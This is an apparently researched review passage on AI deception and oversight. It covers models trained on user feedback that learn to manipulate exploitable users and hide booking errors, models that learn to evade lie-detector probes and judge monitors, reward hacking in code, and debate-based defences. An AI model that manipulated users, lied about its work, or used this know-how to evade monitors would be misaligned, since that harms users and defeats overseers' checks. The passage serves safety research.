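| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

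When all users were exploitable, the benchmarks gave some warning about politics and therapy talk. They gave no warning about the booking model, which scored the same as before training, or about the model that targeted 2% of users. The action-advice model looked less sycophantic than the original.

The worst case was the therapy model trained with safety data. Its toxicity score fell to a third of the original and its sycophancy scores also fell, but the safety data had not reduced its harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A developer relying on these benchmarks would have chosen it over the untrained model.

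Part of the explanation is that the benchmark questions lacked the signs that set off the harmful behaviour, such as notes about a gullible user. One of the researchers, replying to a reader of their online summary, guessed that adding those notes would produce much worse scores. The benchmarks also measured different things, and a quiz about facts can't reveal that an assistant hides booking errors.

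The harmful behaviours consistently carried over from the training conversations to new topics within the same setting, and sometimes to other settings. For instance, the model trained on action advice also lied about bookings. The benchmarks' limits therefore explain the low scores better than narrow behaviour does.

Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't have been a dependable check either. Williams and colleagues asked a therapy model to write out its reasons before replying. It occasionally wrote openly about exploiting a user, but it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes, that a drug would kill the user, yet only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. Training had never rewarded or penalized the written reasoning, so the distortion came from training on the replies alone. The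 written reasoning may also not reflect how the model produced its answer.

The most useful test was to have a judge read replies to the kinds of conversation used in training. This test detected open encouragement of harm but often missed nudges. Outside evaluators usually can't run it because they don't have those conversations.

### How far do the results apply to real advisers?

The experiments assumed that manipulation would earn approval. In therapy talk, the instructions for simulating exploitable users said that these users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision, for example to overspend. In booking, the instructions said that the user "doesn't like errors". In action advice, simulated users who went ahead with the harmful action always had a good experience, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training and filtering can do when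 some users reward manipulation, but not how often real users reward it.

Simulated users may also respond differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models and grew more so as the conversation went on. This comparison covers what users wrote, not how they rated replies, so it matters most for booking and action advice, where the simulated users sent follow-up messages. An unusually agreeable user may make a nudge look more effective than it would be with real people.

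Williams and colleagues answer that only a small minority of real users need to resemble the simulated ones. Later work makes this more plausible, though none of it repeats the filtering experiment. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a logged conversation in which a real user bypassed a chatbot's safeguards and then responded positively to its harmful replies. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model spread false information. This fits the suggestion that the number of bad examples matters more than their share. However, those users were trying to corrupt the model, whereas the exploitable users in therapy talk were victims of manipulation.

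*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on feedback from a commercial chatbot. The chatbot's developers built models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up, and concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and often gave none for early clarifying questions, so the thumbs-up predictor scored long answers above questions. After a failed experiment, the developers used the predictions only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies. This is evidence that real users' approval can reward flattery, though flattery is much milder than what the simulated users rewarded.

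Paid annotators may be harder to exploit than users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate a reply, so it can't adapt to one person's weaknesses and can learn only tactics that work on annotators on average. Annotators who talk with the model are an exception, because they reveal something about themselves in the conversation.

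This protects better against the targeting in therapy talk than against the deception in booking, because the booking lie works on anyone who can't see the log and requires no information about the person. Giving annotators the log would help them catch the lie, but the judge model also had the log and still missed many nudges. Williams and colleagues also cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence of similar effects with real evaluators. Critics later found flaws in that study's training set-up, which make it weaker support than it seemed at the time.

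The filtering results come from an 8-billion-parameter model and a small judge, both from 2024. A stronger judge might have connected the nudge with the booking error, but a stronger adviser might also have written nudges that were harder to connect to the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most attempts to train models not to manipulate have had mixed success, and warns that training models to make true statements can inadvertently reward subtler deception.

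Judge models can detect some subtle manipulation. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), a judge had an AUROC of about 85% across nine categories of manipulation. But those manipulative replies came from a small model that researchers had prompted to manipulate, whereas the booking nudges came from a model trained over many rounds on conversations its judge had not filtered out.

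## When does training against a detector produce honesty, and when evasion?

Training against a detector can produce an honest model if the detector catches nearly every lie, or if the training method gives the model little chance to discover which lies get through. Under other conditions, the same training can produce a model that lies in most of its replies and rarely gets caught. The best evidence comes from two sets of experiments on tasks where researchers could check every answer, so they could count the deceptive replies that a detector missed as well as those it caught.

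### An experiment with checkable lies

Cundy and Gleave used language models to generate DolusChat, their dataset of 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. Each pair comes with background notes for an AI assistant and a question from a user. In one example, according to the notes, an entertainment app recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users on September 1. The company's chief financial officer has heard rumors and asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident. The deceptive reply denies any unusual incidents and mentions that app usage has grown by 12%.

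The imagined developer employs two kinds of labeler. Low-cost labelers prefer a lie when they don't know it is one, while high-cost labelers can recognize lies and reject them. To save money, the developer trains a probe on a small sample checked by the high-cost labelers, then sends those labelers only the replies the probe flags. This setup produces the rewards described earlier: 2 for a lie the probe misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it catches.

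Cundy and Gleave simulated the labels by putting these rewards into the standard formula for comparisons, instead of using human labelers. The simulated labelers preferred a missed lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The stated rewards imply that they should have preferred a caught lie to the truth about 12% of the time, but the paper gives 5%.

High-cost labelers also correct false flags. If the probe mistakenly flags a truthful reply, the labeler restores its full reward, so the mistake costs the developer money but doesn't discourage honesty. An automatic penalty, like the one in the savings example, doesn't correct such mistakes.

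The probe's only role was to influence the labels. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those labels and used GPT-4o to judge whether its replies to new questions were deceptive. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' in 91 of 100 cases.

### Two training methods

Cundy and Gleave compared GRPO, an on-policy method in which the model learns from replies it writes during training, with DPO, an off-policy method in which it learns from a fixed set of existing replies. In GRPO, the model wrote eight replies to each question, a reward model trained on the labels scored them, and training made the better-scoring replies more probable. DPO raised the probability of the preferred reply in each existing pair relative to the other one.

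With on-policy training, deception was rare when the probe caught more than 90% of the lies in the dataset. When it caught less than roughly 70 to 75% of them, more than 85% of the trained model's replies were deceptive. The change was abrupt, but the threshold is approximate, and an appendix places it nearer 60% for the same kind of reward model.

With off-policy training, deception rose gradually as the probe got worse and mostly stayed under 25%. The original model had already lied in 22% of its replies, often because the notes said someone was forcing it to lie. So off-policy training mostly left the model about as honest as before, or made it more honest.

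Cundy and Gleave examined three of the trained models more closely on 100 questions.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught when labeling | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

In the model that lied 93% of the time, training had changed the replies enough that almost all of them scored below the probe's flagging threshold and earned the reward. But many still scored much higher than honest replies. A lower threshold on the same probe would have caught them, though it would also have flagged more honest replies.

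### How much selection the threshold reveals

As calculated earlier, a lie earns an average reward of 2 − 3p if the probe catches every kind of lie with the same probability p, so lying would earn more than telling the truth only if the true positive rate were below one third. The observed threshold is about twice as high. At a true positive rate of 70%, a lie picked at random from the dataset earns −0.1 on average, 1.1 less than the truth. A model that lied indiscriminately would have earned less than an honest one, yet the trained models lied in most of their replies.

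Lying could earn more than honesty even when the probe's true positive rate was above one third, because the model could choose which lies to tell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe catches 90% of one kind of lie and 10% of another, and that the first kind makes up three quarters of the dataset. The overall true positive rate is 70%. The first kind of lie earns an average reward of −0.7, while the second earns 1.7, which is more than telling the truth earns. A model that finds the second kind can therefore lie every time and earn more than an honest model. If the probe instead missed 30% of lies at random, no kind of lie would be harder to detect than another, and honesty would earn the most.

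The gap between one third and the observed threshold roughly measures how much this selection matters. Cundy and Gleave don't report this measure; it comes from arithmetic on their published rewards. It also assumes that the reward model reproduces those rewards accurately, but the model did so only in part.

The reward model had to learn from the labels which lies the probe would miss, and a better probe leaves fewer examples to learn from. Of the 58,500 pairs in the training set, about 17,550 contained undetected lies at a true positive rate of 70%, compared with about 5,850 at 90%. Cundy and Gleave built a stronger reward model that learned directly from the assigned rewards instead of from noisy comparisons. It recognized about 35% of the undetected lies when the true positive rate was 88%, and about 55% when it was 70%. As the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the trained model's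 deception rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's improvement alone can explain so large an increase.

The stronger reward model also moved the turning point from about 60% to about 75%, so a true positive rate that keeps one training run honest may be too low for another. If the outcome depends on the number of undetected lies, a dataset three times as large would need a true positive rate of 90% to match this one at 70%. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which would also make a given detector less protective.

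But probes seem to improve with model size. The probe's AUROC on this dataset rose from 0.981 for a model with one billion parameters to 0.995 for one with 70 billion. Cundy and Gleave ran the full on-policy training only on models with one, three and eight billion parameters. All of them became mostly honest when the probe caught more than 90% of lies, and below that rate the results were too variable to show a trend.

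### Why exploration matters

On-policy training compares several of the model's own replies to the same question. If two of eight replies are lies and one lie scores higher than the other, training can promote the higher-scoring one. Over many questions, this can favor lies that score well over lies that score poorly.

The off-policy method gives the model one lie and one true reply per question. This makes it hard to learn which features of a lie affected the label, but easy to learn which type of reply is usually preferred. At a true positive rate of 70%, the labels prefer the truth in about 70% of pairs, using the 12% figure for caught lies. A model that learns only this overall preference will mostly tell the truth. Cundy and Gleave found that the off-policy models' deception rates stayed fairly close to the share of labels that favoured lying, which suggests they had learned little about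 the probe.

Methods that avoid exploration tend to produce worse models than on-policy methods do, and their protection depends on the data staying fixed. Williams and colleagues also trained their model on batches of labeled conversations, but they collected new ones from the current model in every round, which was enough for the model to switch from lying about bookings to nudging users. A company that repeatedly retrains its adviser on fresh user feedback faces the same risk, whatever it calls its training method.

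### Staying close to an honest model

On-policy training usually includes a cost for moving away from a reference model, which is a copy of the model saved before this stage of training. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the model maximized

reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence is 0 when the two models would give the same replies with the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. Keeping it small is called KL regularization. A larger β here keeps the model closer to its starting point, so it has the opposite effect from the β in the earlier formula for amplification.

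When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a large β brought deception close to zero, but with β below 0.05, about 90% of replies were lies that the probe missed. When the probe caught about 90% of lies, changing β made much less difference. Replies also became less varied and less fluent at low values of β, so someone reading a sample might have noticed a problem.

Regularization penalizes replies that the reference model rarely gives. In an idealized version of this training, the odds of a reply relative to an alternative are multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is its advantage in reward and β is the strength of the regularization. If a lie earns 1.7 when the truth earns 1, training with β at 0.1 multiplies the lie's odds by about 1,100. The trained model will then tell the lie about 10% of the time if the reference model tells it once in 10,000 replies, and 92% of the time if the reference model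 tells it once in 100. Raising β to 0.2 would reduce that 92% to about 25%.

Regularization therefore protects only against the kinds of dishonesty that the reference model already avoids. It is easier to get a reference model that avoids flat denials than one that avoids something as ordinary as selective framing. A large β also limits what the model can learn from its rewards, including useful things. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether strong regularization is practical for the largest models, and they note that developers of reasoning models have been using ever lower values of β.

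Cundy and Gleave also tried removing the high-cost reviewers, so that every flag automatically lowered a reply's reward. This would have saved about 48,600 expert labels in a typical run, and it produced mostly honest models when the probe caught 80 to 90% of lies. But deception increased again when the true positive rate went above 90%, because the threshold needed to catch that many lies also flagged many truthful replies. They suggest that the false flags gave the model extra information about the probe. The result is preliminary, and one unusually deceptive model accounts for part of it. But this variant is the closest to an ordinary penalty, so the result is some reason not to lower a detector's threshold without watching its false positive rate.

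### Random errors and patterned errors

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed. Its experiments applied detectors directly to the replies a model wrote during training. Earlier results on training against detectors were mixed. The paper reports that Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing a model's written reasoning can hide reward hacking without stopping it, and that training against deception probes led to either honesty or evasion in experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026).

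In their main experiments, Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to solve programming problems. A program earned 3 points for passing its tests and another 0.5 for being valid code, but a flaw in the test procedure let a program pass without solving the problem. The team ran each version of the experiment with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the problems. Without a detector, the model ended up relying on the flaw in all ten runs.

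The researchers then subtracted 3 points whenever a detector flagged a program. One detector was a probe trained on other kinds of deception, and another was a judge model about 60 times larger than the model being trained. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. After training with the judge, the model solved only slightly more problems than before, and far fewer than a model trained without the flaw.

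For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. The model could not learn to evade these detectors, because their mistakes followed no pattern. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real ones of equal or higher accuracy at preventing reward hacking and preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

Accuracy combines two kinds of error, so the simulated detectors might have done better only because they caught more exploits. We can check this with the earlier formula for the smallest sufficient penalty. Exploiting the flaw earns 3.5 points before any penalty. An honest attempt earns about 1.55, since the model solved around 35% of problems when reward hacking began to rise sharply. The last column below divides the difference of 1.95 by the gap between the detector's two rates. Wong and colleagues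 didn't make this calculation, and the rates for the real detectors are from tests before training.

| Detector | Exploits flagged | Other programs flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 4.9 |
| Judge model, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 3.1 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 10% | 4.7 |

By this calculation, a 3-point penalty should have come close to deterring reward hacking with the judge and fallen well short with the 70% detector. But the judge did no better in training. It had outperformed the detector on the replies used to test it, and the model moved away from replies of that kind. This is fairly direct evidence that systematic misses do more damage than random ones, as the argument about penalties implies.

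However, the real detectors mostly failed, so matching one was not much of an achievement. Even a detector with purely random errors must be accurate enough for its penalty to make honest attempts the better choice. On the same assumptions, that would take about 83% accuracy.

### What a test before training misses

Wong and colleagues compared four judge models and found that a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had almost the same accuracy on the programming task (86% and 85%), and each caught 67% of exploits. But a model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, while one trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

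A held-out detector, which checks the trained model but never affects its rewards or training data, may not reliably reveal evasion. Wong and colleagues tested this on three runs that had used Qwen3 235B as the judge. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. Three held-out judges lost 34%, 33% and 30%, so the model had become harder for all of them to assess. With only three runs, these figures are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the smallest drop is 12% to 48%. Wong and colleagues say that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

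Evasion can develop even when the behaviour it would hide never appears. In one run, a probe with a low threshold flagged about 60% of the model's programs at first, and all of those flags were false. The model never exploited the flaw, and by the end of training the probe flagged almost nothing. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on known exploits using the newly trained model, and it caught 48% of them, compared with 89% before training. A developer who looked only at the flags would probably have called the run a success, but if the model had discovered the flaw later, the probe would have been much less likely to catch the model exploiting it.

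The researchers got better results with a probe trained on the exact behaviour that training produces. They collected exploits from three runs without a detector, trained a probe on them and repeated the same three runs with a penalty. The model never took up the exploit in these runs, and the probe remained as sensitive as before. With seven new seeds and no other changes, the probe still suppressed reward hacking, but the model showed signs of learning to evade the probe. The seed mostly affects the order of the problems, so a probe may need to match a particular training run very closely. Few developers could afford to run their largest training jobs twice.

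### Better ways to use the same detector

A detector's penalty can be too weak or too strong. Small or infrequent penalties failed to stop reward hacking, and the model learned the exploit without needing to evade the probe. Larger penalties suppressed it more often but also led to more evasion. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs broke down, with the model producing wrong or empty answers that avoided the penalty. In the invented savings example, which left out this risk, a large enough penalty always made plain advice best, provided that the detector never flagged that advice. In practice, a penalty that outweighs every other part of the reward may teach the model mainly to avoid flags.

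When Wong and colleagues filtered out flagged programs instead of penalizing them, training no longer made the probe less sensitive, though the model could still exploit whatever the probe had missed from the start. Filtering brought no benefit with judge models.

Filtering can fail even with perfect labels. Wong and colleagues used the correct answers to identify and remove every successful exploit from training, but the model still learned to reward hack in four of ten runs. The labels counted a program as an exploit only if it tampered with the tests, passed them and didn't solve the problem. Failed attempts at tampering stayed in the data, as did correct programs that had tampered unnecessarily, and the model learned from both. Something similar may have happened with the therapy chatbot, which learned to encourage harmful habits from conversations mild enough to pass its filter.

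Easier problems also reduced reward hacking. The model initially solved 20% of the standard problems. When Wong and colleagues replaced them with a set of which it solved 49%, the share of runs without a detector that ended in reward hacking fell from 100% to 60%. Doubling the length of training didn't change this. An honest attempt earns more reward when the problem is easier, so the exploit has less of an advantage. In the savings example, this would mean raising approval for plain advice instead of lowering approval for manipulation.

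Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to medical advice. Each patient's question came with a leading question suggesting a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and half a point for agreeing with the patient when the patient was wrong. Although correct answers earned more, training made the model more sycophantic. A basic probe penalty didn't reduce the sycophancy, and a basic judge penalty only partly reduced it.

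The researchers lowered the thresholds so that the detectors flagged more replies, and replaced hard questions with easier ones. They also chose a more capable judge and switched the probe from penalties to filtering. With these changes, both detectors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the half-point reward. The model's medical accuracy fell by 1.2% with the probe and not at all with the judge.

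The probe that achieved this was a poor detector. On test data, it caught 75% of sycophantic replies but also wrongly flagged 48% of the others. If it had been used as a penalty, these false positives would have lowered the reward for a lot of good advice. Because it was used as a filter, they just reduced the amount of training data. The filter probably also removed borderline replies that the model might have learned sycophancy from.

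The improvements did not all work well in a third task. The model wrote short biographies and earned extra reward for detail, so it learned to add detail by inventing facts. A better judge with a lower threshold stopped this completely. An improved probe reduced it by only 9%, because the probe caught 68% of biographies with invented facts in testing but only about 30% of those the model produced once it was inventing facts regularly.

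### What separates the good outcomes from the bad

In both studies, the outcome depended on whether training could find replies that received more reward than honest ones, even with the detector in place. Evasion required three things: the detector's misses had to follow a pattern, the model had to try replies that fitted it, and the reward had to favour those replies by enough to outweigh regularization towards the original model. Interventions that removed one of these conditions often prevented evasion. Making the detector's errors random removed the pattern, using a fixed dataset limited what the model could try, and strong regularization or easier problems reduced the advantage of deception.

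Cundy and Gleave's results would have predicted most of the failures Wong and colleagues saw on the programming task. The real detectors caught 51% and 67% of exploits, below the 70 to 75% at which on-policy training had produced deception in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. Wong and colleagues also trained on-policy, with β at only 0.001. The two studies' β values aren't strictly comparable, because the rewards and training details differ, but the model was evidently free to move far from its starting point. Nobody has yet tested whether strong regularization would have kept it honest.

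The studies differ over false positives. Automatic flags seemed to backfire in Cundy and Gleave's experiment once false flags became common, while Wong and colleagues recommend accepting many false flags to catch more exploits. The two results may be compatible, since the medical probe with the very high false positive rate filtered replies instead of penalizing them. But the improved judge also worked, and it combined a lower threshold with a penalty, so a moderate number of false flags may do little harm when the detector is otherwise hard to evade.

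### What known answers leave out

The experiments could measure evasion because somebody knew the right answer. In DolusChat, a deceptive reply contradicts the notes, and in the programming task, hidden tests show whether the program works. The user deciding how much of her savings to give away has nothing comparable to check a reply against. To estimate whether a detector catches 90% of manipulative replies or 60%, a developer needs a collection of replies that someone has already recognized as manipulative. People usually fail to recognize subtle steering, so the collection will contain little of it and the estimated true positive rate will probably be too high.

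DolusChat comes somewhat closer to selective framing than its definition of deception suggests. The instructions for generating it called for lies of omission as well as fabrication, exaggeration and minimization. In an example from those instructions, a consultant asks for a summary of any compliance problems at a medical facility. The deceptive reply lists several things that are in order, mentions some mold, and leaves out that the facility has been dumping hazardous waste in a river. But it also falsely concludes that there were no significant problems, whereas the selectively framed reply about the savings contains no false claim.

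Stating a falsehood is also different from deceiving someone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models often make false claims without intending to mislead. A detector trained on falsehoods could therefore flag innocent mistakes and miss manipulation that uses only true statements.

Later work raises doubts about what the lie detectors had learned to recognize. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tests the same approach on models of up to 70 billion parameters, and separates lies prompted by an added instruction from lies the model told spontaneously. The detectors distinguished instructed lies from the truth well, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00. For spontaneous lies, the AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.72, and guessing would score 0.50. An adviser that learns manipulation from approval ratings has not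 been told to manipulate, so the lower figures are probably more relevant.

Training a detector on a model's own lies may not solve the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors this way with several open-source models. On kinds of lie absent from the training data, the detectors barely beat models simply asked to spot lies, and larger models given the same request often did better.

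It isn't clear that existing manipulation detectors are accurate enough to use safely in training. The best classifier that Jiang and colleagues tested on a realistic mix of replies caught 67% of exploitative ones and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the rest. The judge model whose penalty failed on the programming task had almost the same rates. The classifier wouldn't necessarily fail too, because the penalty needed also depends on how much manipulation raises approval. The exploit more than doubled the model's reward in the programming task, whereas manipulation raised user ratings little or not at all in the book and dilemma experiments. With so small an incentive, a detector that catches two thirds of cases might be enough.

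Both studies also fixed the value of deception in advance. Cundy and Gleave decided that labelers would prefer an undetected lie 73% of the time, and Wong and colleagues made agreeing with a mistaken patient worth half a point. The medical task most resembles manipulation by an adviser, but it used fixed questions from a dataset instead of real patients. Nobody made a decision after reading the replies, so nobody measured whether the sycophantic answers that escaped detection would have influenced a real patient more or less than those that were caught.

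## Can labelers be made better at catching manipulation?

An AI critic can help people judge what an adviser tells them, at least when the question has a right answer. In two experiments from 2025 and 2026, people's accuracy rose by 7 and 16 percentage points when they followed a debate between two AIs, but did not rise when they heard from a single AI adviser. Developers could also teach labelers known manipulation tactics, collect ratings after the consequences of the advice are clear, or warn people as they read, but there is less evidence that these measures work. All four methods are harder to apply to moral questions, because people disagree about which conclusions good advice should lead to.

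### Training people on known tactics

Davidson (2023), in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposed finding out how AIs can manipulate people before a deployed adviser does it. The procedure has four steps:

1. In a secure environment, developers train a persuader AI to convince people of statements, some true and some false, whose truth the developers already know.
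2. A second AI studies the conversations and describes the techniques that worked, in terms that a person can check.
3. Developers train small detectors to recognize each technique.
4. The persuader trains again, now on people who have a detector's help, and the cycle repeats until it stops finding new techniques.

Davidson would then deploy the detectors but never the persuader. The detectors would recognize tactics that the deployed adviser was not trained to use. Developers would repeat the procedure for each new generation of models.

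Because the correct answers are known, the procedure can uncover tactics that no labeler would have flagged. If a participant comes to believe a false statement, something misled her, whether or not she noticed it. The procedure can also measure how much a technique's success depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vivid stories convince 60% of readers when a claim is true and 55% when it is false, while worked calculations convince 60% and 20%. Davidson calls the stories a symmetric technique and the calculations an asymmetric one. He would train advisers to prefer asymmetric techniques, so that being persuaded would be better evidence that a claim is true.

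One weakness Davidson lists is that searching a reply for techniques won't reveal an AI that tactically leaves things out, such as anything good about a group it wants to undermine. The selectively framed reply about the savings works in much the same way. Davidson suggests looking for statistical patterns across many replies instead. For example, a developer could count how often the adviser mentions smaller yearly gifts in 1,000 conversations about charity, but she would have to think of that option first, and the count wouldn't tell a labeler which reply to flag.

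Davidson also expects some tactics to be specific to one context, or impossible to describe in terms people understand, and he worries that a misaligned persuader might deliberately perform badly. He guesses that the method might let people supervise AIs trained with 100 times more effective computing power than they could otherwise manage, but not AIs vastly more intelligent than people. Among other uses, he suggests using the detectors to give AIs less reward for manipulative techniques. This would still penalize only detected manipulation, though with a better detector, so the adviser could still use any tactics that the test environment failed to draw out.

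The essay is a proposal and reports no experiments. The nearest evidence comes from research on psychological inoculation, in which people study manipulative tactics before encountering them. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) review this research in *AI Watchdog*. They cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments, which found that inoculation makes people more discerning without making them distrust everything. In another set of five studies, people who had learned about emotional manipulation got better at identifying it, but they got better at telling truth from falsehood only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used static material such as social media posts, where manipulation isn't mixed with useful help.

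Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the proposal, warned that a list of techniques that reliably work on people would also be valuable to criminals, advertisers and autocrats, and that it's hard to train the public to resist a technique without revealing it. He compared the project to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. But he suggested that the list might be short, because humans have probably been evolving to deceive one another and to resist deception for as long as they have had complex language. A technique that overwhelms nearly everyone may therefore take superhuman ability to use.

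### Philosophy has no answer key

In another comment, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about how AI systems might do philosophy, asked whether the proposal works on philosophical topics. He had doubts because nobody has a list of philosophical statements that we can be very sure are true or false, and because it isn't clear which kinds of argument are good and which are manipulative. Some manipulative tactics might work only in philosophy. Training on other subjects wouldn't reveal them, and training on philosophy itself is impossible without known answers.

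In the savings example, a developer running the first step would need to mark a statement such as "people with savings must give most of them to the poor" as true or false. Without an agreed answer, she couldn't count a change of belief as evidence of manipulation. The techniques are no easier to classify. Some philosophers think that comparing someone who keeps her money to someone who walks past a drowning child is a strong argument about consistency, while others think it gets its force from treating a situation that isn't an emergency as if it were one.

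Lukas Finnveden, who had commented on a draft of the essay, defended the approach. He expected developers to fall back on AIs that imitate human reasoning or produce arguments that people think look good when nobody can check the answers. He saw few plausible ways to do better. One was to find habits of reasoning that work on questions with checkable answers and apply them to questions without. Recognizing how an argument can mislead is one such habit. Finnveden added that this kind of transfer is arguably the root of all human ability to do philosophy, since evolution selected people for practical success and in doing so made them better philosophers than their ape ancestors.

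Dai agreed that practice on empirical questions could help. But he also thought it plausible that philosophical reasoning partly involves a different kind of thinking, which such practice wouldn't capture.

They may both be right about different parts of a reply. A persuader could also hurry the user, skip an option or describe a risk vaguely on factual questions, so labelers could learn to spot these tactics there and then flag them in moral advice. But that training wouldn't teach them to judge whether the adviser's case for the duty itself deserves to persuade anyone. Their skill at spotting tactics may also transfer only partly, as happened when the detector that Jiang and colleagues trained was applied to an unfamiliar kind of customer vulnerability.

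### Giving the labeler an AI critic

A labeler who reads the selectively framed reply without help has to notice what it leaves out. A critic can tell her that the adviser never mentioned giving a smaller sum each year, and she can check this in a few seconds by rereading the reply. With the critic's help, she only has to recognize a fault that the critic points out, instead of finding it herself.

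"AI safety via debate" (Irving et al., 2018) proposes that two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge pick the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so training both AIs to win makes honesty the better strategy.

In the earlier voting example, a single labeler caught 10% of selective framing and wrongly flagged 2% of plain advice, so deterring selective framing took a penalty of 12.5 points. If a critic helps her catch 60% and her false flags rise to 5%, a penalty of about 1.8 points is enough. But if the critic persuades her to flag half of all plain advice instead of 5%, the required penalty is 10 points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a critic has to be accurate as well as persuasive.

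In early experiments in 2022, short debates about reading passages didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' mistakes under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

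Two later experiments tested people on subjects where their existing beliefs could mislead them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with skeptical views about COVID-19, to judge claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and each participant judged only one. In both experiments, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

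| Share of correct answers | Single adviser, before → after | Debate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Science and technology | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The COVID-19 experiment shows that a lone adviser can mislead many judges. When the adviser was wrong and the judge had started out right, only 49% of judges still gave the right answer at the end. When the adviser was right and the judge had started out wrong, 75% switched to the right answer, so the truth had some advantage even without an opposing adviser. Among judges with mainstream views, debate turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% for a single adviser.

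The second experiment provides weaker evidence than its 16-point gain suggests. Participants in the debate group happened to start well below 50%, and their final score is consistent with 53 correct answers out of 92, which isn't clearly better than guessing. The comparison with a single adviser may also overstate debate's advantage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that forcing a single adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy perform artificially badly.

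Carro and colleagues also reanalyzed their data as if the judges had voted in groups. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after. Actual discussion among the judges added nothing. The earlier arithmetic on voting implied that extra labelers don't help when none of them can see the problem. Debate may help at least some of them see it, and combining their votes can then improve accuracy.

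The people in both experiments were judging which of two factual statements was true, not looking for manipulation. A critic that helps with that task might help less with a manipulative reply in which every sentence is accurate. It could also help more, because labelers can easily verify that a reply left out an option. We can't tell which from either experiment.

### Does the help survive training?

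A critic that helps a judge today might stop helping once both the adviser and the critic have been trained to persuade her. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI judge and mathematics problems. One model wrote solutions, and a smaller model that stayed fixed during training judged whether the final answer was correct. In the baseline, the solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that read each solution and criticised errors in it, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

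Without a critic, reward kept rising while the solutions got worse and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With a critic, the verdicts' reliability stayed roughly steady for much longer. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But accuracy also held up after the peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when the peak has passed.

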